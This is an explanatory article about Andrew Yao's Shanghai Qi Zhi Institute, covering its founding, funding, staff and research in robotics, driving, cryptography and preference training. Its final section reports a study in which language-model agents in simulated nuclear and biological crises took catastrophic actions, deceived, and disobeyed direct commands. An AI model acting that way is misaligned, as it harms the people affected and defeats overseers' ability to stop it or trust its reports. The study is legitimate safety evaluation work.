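# Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute: Andrew Yao's research institute and its part in AI safety

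## How the institute was set up and who works there

The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute (上海期智研究院, or SQZ) is a non-profit research institute in Shanghai that works on artificial intelligence (AI), quantum information and their overlap with other sciences. The computer scientist Andrew Chi-Chih Yao founded it in 2020 with the support of the city government, and he directs it. "Qi Zhi" is Yao's given name in Chinese. The institute is legally separate from Tsinghua University in Beijing, where Yao has worked since 2004, but many of its scientists are also professors at Tsinghua and may publish papers or sign statements while holding both posts.

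### Andrew Yao and Tsinghua

Andrew Yao was born in Shanghai in 1946 and moved to Taiwan with his family after 1949, as the Taiwanese columnist 陳 (2026) recounts in *知彼知己*. He earned a doctorate in physics at Harvard in 1972 and a second, in computer science, at the University of Illinois in 1975. His staff page at Tsinghua (清华大学, *姚期智 教授*) lists posts at MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, then one at Princeton from July 1986 to June 2004. In 2000 he won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for work on the theory of computation. Part of that work founded communication complexity, the study of how much information separate parties must exchange to compute something together. Yao also posed the "millionaires' problem", in which two rich people want to find out which of them is richer without revealing how much they have. The methods that grew out of it, known as secure multi-party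 computation, let several parties compute a joint result while keeping their own data private.

Yao took up a full-time post at Tsinghua in September 2004. In 2005 he started the Yao Class, a selective undergraduate programme in computer science and the first of the institutions he has built there. The programme has a strong reputation. In 2026 a screenshot circulated on social media showing an intern's pay at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek as 5,500 yuan a day, against a usual 500 to 1,000, and some commenters thought this was a special rate for a few Yao Class students. The reporter 宋 (2026), in *撑起全球AI半边天？*, treated the screenshot as unconfirmed.

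Yao's research base at Tsinghua is the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (IIIS), which combines computer science with physics, finance and biology and has its own quantum computing laboratory. He founded it in 2011 according to *Andrew Chi-Chih Yao*, a profile from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), or at the end of 2010 according to 陳. Yao chairs I-AIIG's academic committee. He added an undergraduate AI programme, the Zhi Class, in 2019, and according to 陳 he became the first dean of Tsinghua's College of AI in 2024. All of these belong to the university in Beijing, and the Shanghai institute has no formal authority over them.

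### The founding in Shanghai

Between 2018 and 2020 Yao also set up four institutes that are not departments of Tsinghua. I-AIIG lists them as the Turing AI Institute in Nanjing, the Core Technology Institute in Xi'an, the Zhongguancun Haihua Institute in Beijing and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. It describes their common purpose as "AI-inspired fundamental research across disciplines".

The Nanjing institute, a body of the same kind, opened on 20 April 2018, when Yao signed a contract and unveiled a plaque with the secretary of the city's Communist Party committee and a vice mayor, according to IIIS, Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua-Nanjing Joint Establishment of Nanjing Turing AI Institute* (2018). China has many such institutes. 周 (2024), in *加强高校地方研究院建设 促进科技创新和产业创新深度融合*, describes them as independent legal entities that a university and a local government set up by agreement, usually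 to do research, turn results into products, incubate companies and attract talent. The case for them is that local industry needs research that universities are able to do, and an ordinary contract between a university and a firm solves, at best, that one firm's problem.

Tsinghua had a less prominent role in Shanghai. Another column in the same Taiwanese series, 陳 (2026), in *知彼知己*, dates the official unveiling to January 2020 and describes the institute as an independent non-profit that Yao initiated and the Shanghai Municipal People's Government supported. 陳 does not mention Tsinghua as a founder. In its review of 2024, the city's science and technology commission, 上海市科学技术委员会, lists the Qi Zhi Institute alongside a separate body that carries the university's name, the Shanghai Tsinghua International Innovation Center. So it seems safer to call the institute Yao's than a branch of Tsinghua.

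The column is weak evidence for the details. It appeared more than six years after the event, cites no documents, and doesn't give the day of the ceremony or the municipal department that handled the matter. However, the date it gives falls within the period that I-AIIG gives for all four institutes.

陳 also suggests why Shanghai was chosen. The city had picked AI, integrated circuits and biomedicine as its three leading industries. Factories in the surrounding Yangtze delta can supply parts for robots and quantum equipment, and the city's banks, hospitals and ports offer places to run trials. The explanation is plausible, but it is the columnist's interpretation, not a statement from Yao or the city.

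### A "new-type R&D institution"

Chinese officials use the term "new-type R&D institution" (新型研发机构) for research bodies that are outside the ordinary system of universities and state institutes and have more freedom in how they hire, spend and organise their work. Shanghai issued trial rules for them in March 2019, about ten months before the Qi Zhi Institute opened. According to the Shanghai science and technology commission's 2021 budget (上海市科学技术委员会, *上海市2021年市级部门预算*), these rules encourage "social forces" (founders outside the government) to set up such institutions and try new ways of running them.

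The city counts the Qi Zhi Institute as a new-type R&D institution. The commission included it in the chapter on these institutions in its reviews of 2024 and 2025, alongside bodies such as the Tsung-Dao Lee Institute, which does physics, and the Shanghai Academy of AI for Science.

The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission (上海市科学技术委员会) keeps a register of institutions set up by private founders and subsidizes those that do best in a performance review. The register had 27 institutions for 2024 and 36 by the end of 2025. The commission's reviews do not name them, so it is unclear whether the Qi Zhi Institute is registered. It could well fall outside the scheme, because the municipal government helped to start it.

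Money reaches new-type institutions by another route too. In 2024 the commission gave what it calls long-cycle funding to those that carry out strategic tasks for the city. Its review of 2025, again by 上海市科学技术委员会, sets out the terms in more detail:

- The city first settles what an institution is for, derives its tasks from that, and sets its resources according to the tasks.
- Support is stable for three to five years.
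- The money comes as a "budget plus negative list", an arrangement under which an institution may spend its budget as it sees fit except on listed items.
- The commission sets milestones for research, for the transfer of results and for support to industry, and assigns an officer to follow progress.

This is much more comfortable for a research group than a string of one-year project grants, but it also gives the city a say in what counts as success. The commission's interests show in its entries on the institute for 2024 and 2025, neither of which mentions AI safety. The 2024 entry records theoretical work on AI, work on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that needs less data, and three incubated companies. The 2025 entry records joint work with Huawei, Tencent, China Telecom and the carmaker Li Auto in privacy-preserving computing, self-driving, computer architecture and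 medicine, and singles out a camera-based driver-assistance technology as widely used.

The entries for 2024 and 2025 don't give the institute's budget, headcount or number of research groups, and neither does 陳. The commission does report staffing for Shanghai's new mathematics institute, which has more than 110 scholars in ten teams. The Qi Zhi Institute was also not among the 30 units listed under the commission's own departmental budget in 2021, when the commission planned to spend about 4.8 billion yuan. This is consistent with the institute being an independent entity, in which case any money from the commission would have come as grants or programme funding rather than as the budget of a subordinate office.

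Independent status can limit pay, because a Chinese non-profit that wants tax exemption has to keep its average salaries under a ceiling. This is a difficulty for an institute that competes with technology companies for staff. In 2024 the commission reported that the standard had been clarified for new-type institutions registered as private non-enterprise units, a common legal form for Chinese non-profits. 陳's description is consistent with that form, though 陳 does not name it.

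### Groups, joint appointments and students

Yao is the institute's director (院长). Its researchers work in groups, each led by a principal investigator. Most principal investigators keep their university posts under what 陳 calls a dual-appointment system, which the institute uses to take on scholars from Tsinghua, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Zhejiang universities. This system avoids the fixed staff quotas of Chinese universities and lets people from rival universities work in the same place. For a professor at IIIS, joining means having a second group, or a second location for the same group, about a thousand kilometres from Beijing.

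A research group at the institute can include part-time researchers and doctoral students as well as its principal investigator. In 2025, a paper from the team of the principal investigator Jiang Li (蒋力) won an outstanding paper award at ACM Multimedia, a leading conference on multimedia computing. According to a copy of the institute's home page, 上海期智研究院, the first author, Liu Fangxin, was a part-time researcher at the institute, and another author, Wang Junjie, was a doctoral student trained jointly by the institute and a university. Jiang supervised the work.

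The home page also lists scientists who had papers accepted at the main conferences of 2025. The table names ten of them and gives each conference's subject to indicate what they work on.

| Scientist | Conference in 2025 | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Xu Wei (徐葳) | ACL | language processing |
| He Tianxing (贺天行) | ACL | language processing |
| Yuan Yang (袁洋) | ACL | language processing |
| Fang Zhixuan (房智轩) | ACL | language processing |
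| Yu Yu (郁昱) | CRYPTO | cryptography |
| Chen Yilei (陈一镭) | CRYPTO | cryptography |
| Jiang Li (蒋力) | ACM Multimedia | multimedia computing |
| Gao Yang (高阳) | RSS | robotics |
| Xu Huazhe (许华哲) | RSS, ICML, CVPR | robotics, machine learning, computer vision |
| Yi Li (弋力) | CVPR | computer vision |

It is only a rough guide, since researchers in nearly every branch of computing now work with language models, and many who publish at ACL are not linguists. There is more evidence about Yuan Yang's work. The list of Yao's recent papers at I-AIIG includes several that he wrote with Yuan, on reasoning in language models and automated theorem proving. Xu Wei is also a vice dean of IIIS. Both Xu and He Tianxing have signed statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which are meetings between Chinese and foreign scientists about the risks of AI.

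Joint appointments also let a Yao Class graduate stay at Tsinghua for a doctorate at IIIS, under a professor who leads a group in Shanghai, and do part of the research there. The columnist 陳 does not report how many graduates have done so. 陳 does mention cooperation with IIIS on training postdoctoral and other young scientists, who receive funding for their own projects. 陳 also describes Beijing as educating people and doing theory while Shanghai explores new fields and applications, but Shanghai does theory too, including the work its cryptographers publish at CRYPTO.

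The formal doctoral scheme has different partners. The institute names Shanghai Jiao Tong, Tongji, East China Normal and ShanghaiTech universities, all in Shanghai. In July 2025 it announced an "SQZ Future Scholars" programme at a forum it held during the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, and on 19 September it held an opening ceremony for that year's jointly trained doctoral students. Xu Wei chaired the ceremony, and Yao and an official from the commission's basic research division attended. The institute has also applied to the Ministry of Education for its own quota of academic doctoral places. If the ministry agrees, the institute will depend less on its partners for places and less on Beijing for young researchers.

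### Whose work is it?

Because so many people hold two posts, it is easy to credit work to the wrong institution. The institute's home page presents ACL papers by Yao and five principal investigators as the work of its own staff, and Tsinghua could equally claim the same papers. Below, a paper counts as the institute's work only if its author line names the institute. Authors often list more than one affiliation, so a paper can count as the work of both the institute and Tsinghua. This rule doesn't show who paid for the research or in which city the authors did it.

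Yao co-wrote "Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress", published in *Science* in 2024, with a group that included the deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The paper does not count as the institute's work just because he directs the institute.

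## Research in machine learning, robotics, chips, quantum computing and cryptography

The institute's name appears on papers about video games, robots, self-driving cars and cryptography, nearly always next to Tsinghua's. Three scientists with posts at both institutions, Gao Yang, Xu Huazhe and Zhao Hang, are senior authors on much of the work on robots and driving.

### Learning from little practice

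Reinforcement learning usually takes an enormous amount of practice. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, played 21 million games in training. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* that a professional human player, at about five games a day, would need 11,500 years to play as many. This hardly matters for a game that a computer can run quickly, but a robot arm can't practise millions of times.

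Their system, EfficientZero, learns Atari video games from the equivalent of two hours of play. It builds on an earlier system, MuZero, which learns a model of the game that predicts what will follow from a move. MuZero uses this model to search through possible moves before picking one. With only two hours of play to learn from, its model is inaccurate, which makes the search unreliable.

EfficientZero changes three things. First, it trains the model to bring its predicted states closer to the states the game actually reaches. Each comparison covers hundreds of numbers, so the model learns much more from it than from the score. Second, the network predicts the total reward over several moves instead of the reward at each one. In Pong, for example, it is easier to predict that a player who stands still will miss the ball than to predict exactly when. Third, EfficientZero uses its model to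 correct for the age of the games in its memory. Earlier versions of the player played those games, so their results are a poor guide to how the current version would do.

The abstract of the EfficientZero paper gives a mean score of 194.3% of human performance and a median of 109.0%, while the results section gives 190.4% and 116.0%. By either set of figures, EfficientZero was the first system to beat the average human score with so little data. A few games with very high scores pull the mean well above the median. DQN, an older system, reached a mean of 220% and a median of 96% with 500 times as much data.

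Only one of the five authors, Gao, lists the institute as an affiliation. The others list Tsinghua or the University of California, Berkeley. The institute was still working on the problem in 2024.

### Training a robot in simulation

Training a robot in the real world is slow, and falls can damage its motors. Researchers can instead train a policy (the program that turns what the robot senses into commands to its joints) in a simulator and then move it to a real machine. Zhuang, Fu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Robot Parkour Learning* with a low-cost four-legged robot that learned to run, climb, leap, crawl and squeeze through gaps. The institute comes first in the paper's list of affiliations and supported the project together with the US Office of Naval Research.

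The training went as follows:

1. The researchers trained a separate policy for each skill. In the simulator each policy received exact facts about the obstacle ahead, such as its distance and height, which a real robot would not have. The reward had three parts: moving forward at about one metre per second, using little energy, and staying "alive".
2. At first the robot could pass through the obstacles at a cost. With solid obstacles, a beginner gets stuck in front of them and never finds out that climbing pays. As the robot improved, the simulator made the obstacles harder.
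3. The obstacles became solid, and training continued under realistic physics.
4. The five specialist policies then taught a single policy that had only a depth camera and the robot's sense of its own body. This step is called distillation.
5. To prepare for the real world, the researchers varied friction and motor strength in the simulator and added noise to its camera images. On the real robot they smoothed the camera images and capped the force of the motors.

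The cost in the second step is a negative reward:

r = −Σ (α₅ · 1[p] + α₆ · d(p)) · v

The sum runs over sample points p on the robot's body. 1[p] is 1 if p is inside an obstacle and 0 otherwise, d(p) is how deep p is inside the obstacle, v is the robot's forward speed, and α₅ and α₆ are fixed weights. Without the factor v, the robot could keep its total penalty low by moving through the obstacle quickly.

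The real robot climbed obstacles 0.40 metres high, about one and a half times its own height, and leapt gaps of 0.60 metres. It succeeded in eight of ten trials at each setting. In simulation, policies that trained on solid obstacles from the start never learned to climb or leap, so the passable obstacles were essential. Although nobody had programmed it to, the robot also pushed itself back after a failed climb to get a better run-up. The main limitation is that people have to build a new simulated environment by hand for each new kind of skill.

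*Extreme Parkour with Legged Robots* (2023), released the same month, went further, reporting high jumps of twice the robot's height and long jumps of twice its length. *PIE* (2024) criticised Zhuang and colleagues for describing obstacles to the robot in training mostly by their geometry, which makes it hard to prepare a robot for ground that shape alone doesn't capture. The paper also argued that information is lost when one policy teaches another.

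### Learning from demonstrations

A robot can also learn by copying human demonstrations, which avoids the need to design a reward but can require many demonstrations. Diffusion Policy, a leading method, needed 100 to 200 for each real task, and collecting them could take days.

Ze, Zhang and colleagues (2024) needed only 40 demonstrations in *3D Diffusion Policy*, which again lists the institute as the first affiliation. Their method turns a depth image from a single camera into a cloud of points in space. It removes the table and the floor, keeps 512 or 1,024 points, and compresses these into 64 numbers. It discards colour so that changes in an object's appearance matter less. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, then produces the movement. In training, the researchers add random noise to the demonstrated movements and the network learns to remove it. In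 use, the network starts from pure noise and refines it in ten steps into a short sequence of actions, guided by the 64 numbers and the robot's current pose.

The robot succeeded 85% of the time on four real tasks. Over 72 simulated tasks, the average success rate was 74.4%, compared with 59.8% for the original Diffusion Policy. But the original did slightly better on six tasks with deformable objects, with 90.5% against 87.8%.

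By 2026 Gao's group was working on how to collect demonstrations for humanoid robots. This is usually done by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely while keeping it from falling over. *HuMI* (Nai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) collects demonstrations without the robot. A person wearing trackers on the waist and feet performs the task with two handheld grippers that carry cameras. The robot is only about 130 centimetres tall and can't copy every adult movement, so a screen shows the demonstrator in real time how its body would follow. All the equipment fits in a backpack.

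HuMI combines imitation with reinforcement learning. A diffusion policy trained on the demonstrations processes the camera images five times a second and sets targets for the hands and pelvis. A controller trained by reinforcement learning adjusts the joints 50 times a second to meet those targets.

In 15 minutes, experienced users collected 60 usable demonstrations of drawing a sword from its scabbard, compared with 18 by teleoperation. After the researchers trained the robot on 350 demonstrations of squatting to pick up a bottle, it succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts in new rooms with new objects. In a kneeling task, the robot succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts when the demonstrators had used the live preview, but in only 1 of 10 when they had not. These samples are small, and the system is some way from being a general-purpose helper because each task needs its own low-level controller and the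 robot sometimes loses its balance. The researchers also tested only one model of robot.

### Self-driving cars

Zhao's group works on driving systems that state a decision in words before steering. In theory, this lets the car use a language model's general knowledge of the world and lets people see why the car acted. But the planned path can contradict the stated decision. *DriveMA* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model outputs the decision to accelerate at a green light, then plans a path on which the car barely moves.

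DriveMA first states a short decision, such as to accelerate and go straight, and then generates the path. Because a computer can work out from any path whether the car speeds up, brakes or turns, it can check one against the other. The researchers used this to label recordings of expert driving automatically, and then to train the model by reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives one reward for the whole answer. DriveMA gives one reward for the decision and another for the path, and the path's reward includes a bonus for matching the decision. The model produces several answers to each scene, and training compares each reward r with the other answers' rewards for the same part:

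A = (r − μ) / σ

Here μ is the average and σ is the standard deviation (a small constant in the formula prevents division by zero). A bad decision therefore gets no credit from a good path.

The table gives results for the smaller of two models, which has two billion parameters, on a benchmark from the robotaxi company Waymo. The benchmark focuses on rare and difficult situations, and its score reflects human raters' preferences.

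| Training | Rater score | Decision and path agree |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 7.741 | not applicable |
| Decision, then path | 7.804 | 90.59% |
| The same, after practice on driving questions | 7.893 | 91.31% |
| With ordinary reinforcement learning added | 7.978 | 95.95% |
| With separate rewards for decision and path | 8.060 | 98.79% |

This was a record when the paper appeared in May 2026, and a model twice the size raised it to 8.079. The margin was thin, since the previous best, RAP, which doesn't use language, had scored 8.043. RAP also stayed ahead on another benchmark, NAVSIM, with 93.8 against 91.2. The agreement figures need some care because the model was trained on the same measure that the researchers used to test it. The most impressive result may be that the reinforcement learning for the Waymo test used only 479 scenes with expert scores.

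An earlier system from the partnership with Li Auto, *DriveAgent-R1* (Zheng, Mao and colleagues, 2025), can use tools to examine a scene more closely when it is unclear. It can zoom in on part of the image, fetch the view from another camera, estimate distances or locate objects in three dimensions. In one example, it zooms in on the cars ahead, detects that they have had a minor collision, and changes its plan to slowing down and stopping. Using the tools takes time, so the model also learns when to skip them. In training, it earns a bonus for using them only if the result beats its average without them. With three billion parameters, it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5 and human drivers at choosing what a car should do over the next eight seconds, although GPT-5 ran with its extended reasoning switched off.

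### Chips

Chip designs are harder to credit to the institute. The city's review of 2025 mentions joint work in computer architecture, but no published chip design seems to list the institute in its author line.

One chip paper comes from Yao's wider circle. *Gemini* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists affiliations with Tsinghua, Xi'an Jiaotong University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and IIISCT, apparently the Core Technology Institute that Yao set up in Xi'an. Gemini, which is unrelated to Google's AI models, is a tool for designing AI processors out of chiplets, small chips that work together in one package. Small chips are easier to make without defects. In one manufacturing process, about 18% of 800-square-millimetre chips are usable, compared with 75% of 200-square-millimetre chips. But the links between chiplets use more energy and carry less data than wires inside a single chip.

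The tool searches simultaneously for the best way to divide the processor and the best way to spread a neural network's layers over its cores. The resulting design was 1.98 times as fast and 1.41 times as energy-efficient as an established design called Simba, and cost 14.3% more. These figures come from the tool's own models of speed, energy and cost, not from a manufactured chip. Cai and colleagues also found that dividing a processor into a moderate number of chiplets saves money at almost no loss, while dividing it too finely makes everything worse.

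### The lattice preprint of April 2024

On 10 April 2024 the cryptographer Chen Yilei posted a preprint that, if correct, would have undermined confidence in the encryption now replacing older systems around the world. *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (Chen, 2024) lists the author's affiliations as Tsinghua's IIIS, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Tsinghua funded the work.

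A large quantum computer could break much of the public-key encryption in use today, so cryptographers have looked for problems that even a quantum computer would find hard. Many of these problems involve lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. It is easy to describe such a grid and very hard to find the shortest step between two of its points. A related problem is "learning with errors" (LWE). Someone has a secret list of n numbers, s, and gives out many equations of the form

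b = a · s + e (mod q)

where a is a random list of numbers, e is a small random error, and "mod q" means that only the remainder after division by q counts. Without the errors, anyone could find s with school algebra. With them, nobody knew an efficient method. Smart, in *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE*, explains what depends on this: most of the quantum-resistant algorithms that the US standards agency NIST had selected, and also fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it.

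Chen claimed to have a quantum algorithm that solves LWE in polynomial time when q is large enough compared with the errors. Polynomial time means that the work grows only moderately with the size of the problem. The algorithm would also give an estimate of the shortest step in any lattice to within a factor of about n^4.5, because of a known link between the two problems. In *That IACR preprint*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2024) wrote that the best efficient methods until then could be wrong by a factor that grows exponentially with n, and he called the result "an extremely big deal" if correct. The algorithm repeated a routine of nine quantum steps. Each run was supposed to produce one error-free equation about the secret s, and about n of these would be enough to solve for it.

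Even so, the algorithm would not have broken the systems in use. With errors as small as those in Kyber, the main encryption scheme NIST had chosen, it requires q to be at least around n². For n = 768, a size Kyber uses, that is roughly 590,000, but Kyber's q is 3,329. The worry was that someone would improve the method.

The claim lasted eight days, until Chen added a note on 18 April that Step 9 contained "a bug, which I don't know how to fix" (Schneier 2024, *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*). Step 9 extracts the equation, so without it the algorithm doesn't solve LWE. Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick had found the error independently, according to *A quick post on Chen’s algorithm*. The Quantum Insider's *Scientists Spot Mistake in Proposed PQC-Cracking Algorithm* (2024) treated the episode as science working as it should. Schneier, a security specialist, was less reassured and wrote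 that lattice systems had not been analysed nearly enough for anyone to be confident in them.

### Companies and Yao's venture fund

The city's review of 2024 credited the institute with incubating three companies. Spirit AI, a robotics company, has a documented tie to the institute but may not be one of the three. In the HuMI paper, Gao and the three lead authors list Spirit AI as an affiliation along with the institute and IIIS, and the acknowledgments include a "Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute & Spirit AI Innovation Program". The paper doesn't specify what the programme pays for or whether the institute owns part of the company. The Beijing Natural Science Foundation and a research centre that Tsinghua runs with the firm Keystone Electrical also funded the project.

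In September 2020, Liao reported in *China's First Turing Award Winner Starts Fund to Invest in AI, Blockchain* that Yao also planned a venture capital fund for young companies in AI, blockchain and quantum computing. The fund would raise between 500 million and 1 billion US dollars in its first phase. Tsinghua was to invest as a limited partner, and some IIIS researchers were to help manage the fund. Yao would advise on the technology but stay out of fundraising and daily business. Liao relied on unnamed insiders, described plans rather than money already raised, and did not mention the Shanghai institute.

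## AI safety research by the institute's scientists

Most of the institute's research is meant to make AI systems more capable. A smaller part deals with alignment (making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend) and the dangers of systems that act on their own. Two papers in this smaller part list the institute as an author affiliation. In 2024 the group of Wu Yi, a reinforcement learning researcher at IIIS and the institute, compared the main ways of training language models on human preferences. In 2025 Xu Wei's group tested how language models behave when making decisions in a simulated crisis.

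### How preference training works

A language model starts by learning to predict text. To turn it into an assistant, developers first train it to imitate good answers. They then use people's preferences to improve it further:

1. The model gives two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r, so that the answers people chose score higher. The usual assumption is that a person prefers answer w to answer l with probability σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 means about 88%.
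3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The standard algorithm for this step is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far a single update can move the model.

In the third step the model tries to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where x is the question, y is the answer, π is the probability that the model gives that answer, and π_ref is the probability under the reference model, usually a copy from before this step. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from the reference, and β sets how much that movement costs. The penalty matters because the reward model is only an approximation of what people want. Without it, the language model can drift towards answers that score well and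 are no good, such as needlessly complicated ones.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in 2023, does without the reward model. Its inventors showed that the formula above has an exact solution that links the reward to the probabilities of the trained model. The model can therefore learn straight from the pairs by minimising

L = −log σ( β · [ log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l)) ] )

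averaged over all pairs of a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l. This is much simpler to run, and by 2024 DPO was behind many of the best results on academic benchmarks. The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude had used PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, set out to explain the difference. Of the nine authors only Wu lists the institute, alongside Tsinghua and a company called OpenPsi, so the institute's claim to the paper is thin.

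### What the DPO loss leaves open

The expression in square brackets can be rearranged as

log(π(w)/π(l)) − log(π_ref(w)/π_ref(l))

The second term never changes during training, so the loss depends only on how many times more likely the preferred answer is than the rejected one. It doesn't limit how unlikely both answers become or what happens to the other answers.

Suppose a reference model gives three possible answers with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and people have compared only the first two and preferred the first. The table shows two models that training might produce, with the loss calculated at β = 0.1.

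| | Preferred | Rejected | Unrated | Ratio of first two | DPO loss | Divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Model A | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 40 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Model B | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.959 | 40 | 0.53 | 1.41 |

Model A mostly gives the answer people preferred, while Model B gives an answer that nobody rated almost 96% of the time. DPO scores the two models equally, but the penalty used with PPO is larger for Model B. It is 0.8 · log 2 + 0.02 · log 0.05 + 0.18 · log 0.9, or about 0.48, for Model A and about 1.41 for Model B. With β at 0.1, PPO would still favor Model B if the reward model scored its answers more than about 0.09 higher on average than Model A's.

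Xu and colleagues proved that every model PPO can produce by maximising its objective also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot produce some of the models that minimise the DPO loss. In their example, the reference model never gives the third answer, yet a model trained with DPO can give it 90% of the time.

The researchers also tested DPO and PPO on a toy problem with eight questions and eight answers, because a proof about what a loss permits doesn't show what training will do. DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the preference data from 0.11 to 0.23, while such answers stayed rare under PPO. The reward model had also overrated some of them, but the penalty kept the PPO model from favoring them.

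### The experiments

The test most closely related to safety used SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 pairs of answers with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The researchers preferred the more helpful answer if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They trained the seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 and scored the results with evaluation models not used in training. They measured helpfulness relative to Beaver, a model released by the dataset's makers.

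| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO, after imitating the dataset's safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs in which both answers are unsafe | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs in which both are safe | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

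DPO did badly at first because the answers in the dataset were unlike those the model would have written. First training the model to imitate the dataset's safe answers narrowed that gap. Iterative DPO closes it by having the model write new answers in each round and a reward model pick the better ones. This made the model as safe as PPO did but much less helpful, and it needs a reward model, which DPO was meant to avoid.

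The gap was smaller on ordinary dialogue. GPT-4, acting as the judge, rated PPO's answer better in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, and rated the rest as ties.

The methods differed most clearly on programming problems. The researchers trained the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on CodeContest, a set of competition problems. For each problem, the model made a thousand attempts and could submit ten programs. It solved 15.2% of the test problems after imitation alone and 22.4% after PPO, compared with 16.4% for DeepMind's larger AlphaCode. After DPO it solved none, and much of its output was meaningless code. The theory allows this kind of failure, but the result doesn't prove that the theory explains it.

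PPO had looked weak in academic work partly because it is easy to run badly. With small batches of 64 examples, it cut the 34-billion-parameter model's success on introductory problems from another set, APPS, from 38.6% to 18.0%. Three changes then raised the figure to 44.4%:

- rescaling the learning signal within each batch (38.1%),
- using much larger batches (42.3%),
- letting the reference model slowly follow the model in training (44.4%).

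The abstract's claim that PPO surpasses other methods "in all cases" is slightly overstated. With the smallest Code Llama, PPO did slightly worse on APPS than imitation alone, scoring 29.4% against 30.0% on introductory problems. PPO also had a near-perfect reward on the programming tasks, because a computer can check whether code passes its tests. Harmlessness is much harder to score, and the researchers left open how to train a reliable enough reward model. The weakness in the DPO loss follows from its algebra, so it doesn't depend on the models tested, which are now old.

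### Faster reinforcement learning

Wu's later work includes systems for running reinforcement learning at scale. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lists IIIS, the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology as affiliations, but not the institute, so it does not count as the institute's work.

AReaL is designed to reduce the time that chips sit idle during training. A model that reasons at length may write a few hundred words for one question and tens of thousands for another, and in most systems every chip has to wait for the longest answer in the batch before training can continue. AReaL splits the chips into two groups, one that writes answers continuously and another that trains the model on them as soon as a batch is full. When a new version of the model is ready, the writing chips load it mid-answer and carry on, so a single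 answer may contain parts written by several versions.

As with EfficientZero's stored games, the age of the answers is a problem. AReaL limits it with a simple rule. It starts a new answer only if

⌊(N − 1)/B⌋ ≤ i + η

where N is the number of answers so far, including the new one, B is the batch size, i is the current version of the model and η is the largest permitted lag. With batches of 100, a lag of 4 and version 10 in training, the system can have started at most 1,500 answers. Setting η to zero brings back the ordinary method.

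AReaL also changes PPO. Standard PPO keeps the model close to the version that generated the answers, so old answers would pull it back towards a worse version. AReaL instead keeps the model close to a recent version and corrects for the age of the data separately.

According to the abstract, the system trains models up to 2.77 times as fast as comparable systems on mathematics and programming tasks, with equal or better accuracy. The figure in the introduction is up to 2.57 times. Fu and colleagues presented the work in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In follow-up work, *AReaL-Hex* (2025) adapts the system to mixtures of different chips, and *AReaL-DTE* (2026) adapts it to training agents.

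This work can hardly be called safety research. The reward in AReaL depends on whether the final answer is correct, not on human preferences. The same system could train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the published tests measure skill. Another follow-up, *AREAL-DTA* (2026), mentions possible consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". This wording is standard in machine learning papers, and it fits work whose purpose is speed.

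### Language models in simulated catastrophes

Xu Wei's group studied what can go wrong when a language model works as an agent, choosing its own actions over a series of steps. In *Nuclear Deployed*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) put 12 models in charge of decisions in simulations of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. Three of the four authors list the institute as an affiliation, so the paper is a much clearer example of the institute's own safety research than the DPO study.

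Developers commonly want an assistant to be helpful, harmless and honest. These aims rarely conflict in everyday use, but when an agent has an urgent mission, the action that seems to serve it best may also be catastrophic and awkward to report honestly. The researchers built a three-stage evaluation around such trade-offs and ran 14,400 simulations, an average of 1,200 per model.

The agents sometimes took catastrophic actions and engaged in deception without being deliberately induced to do either. They could also violate instructions and direct commands from a superior. Such disobedience is relevant to loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, because a command is the simplest way to stop an agent. Stronger reasoning often increased the risks. This suggests that more capable models are not necessarily more careful, though models that differ in reasoning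 usually differ in other parts of their training too.

Xu and colleagues published the study in July 2025 in the *Findings* series of the ACL conference. The simulation results are good evidence that such behaviour can happen, because if a model launches a simulated strike against orders, its training did not rule this out.

The simulations are much weaker evidence of how often this would happen in real use. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out the danger, so the rates depend on their choices, and running thousands more simulations of the same kind would not change that. A model may also treat the situation as a story or a game. A real weapons system would presumably have people and technical locks between a model's decision and a launch.

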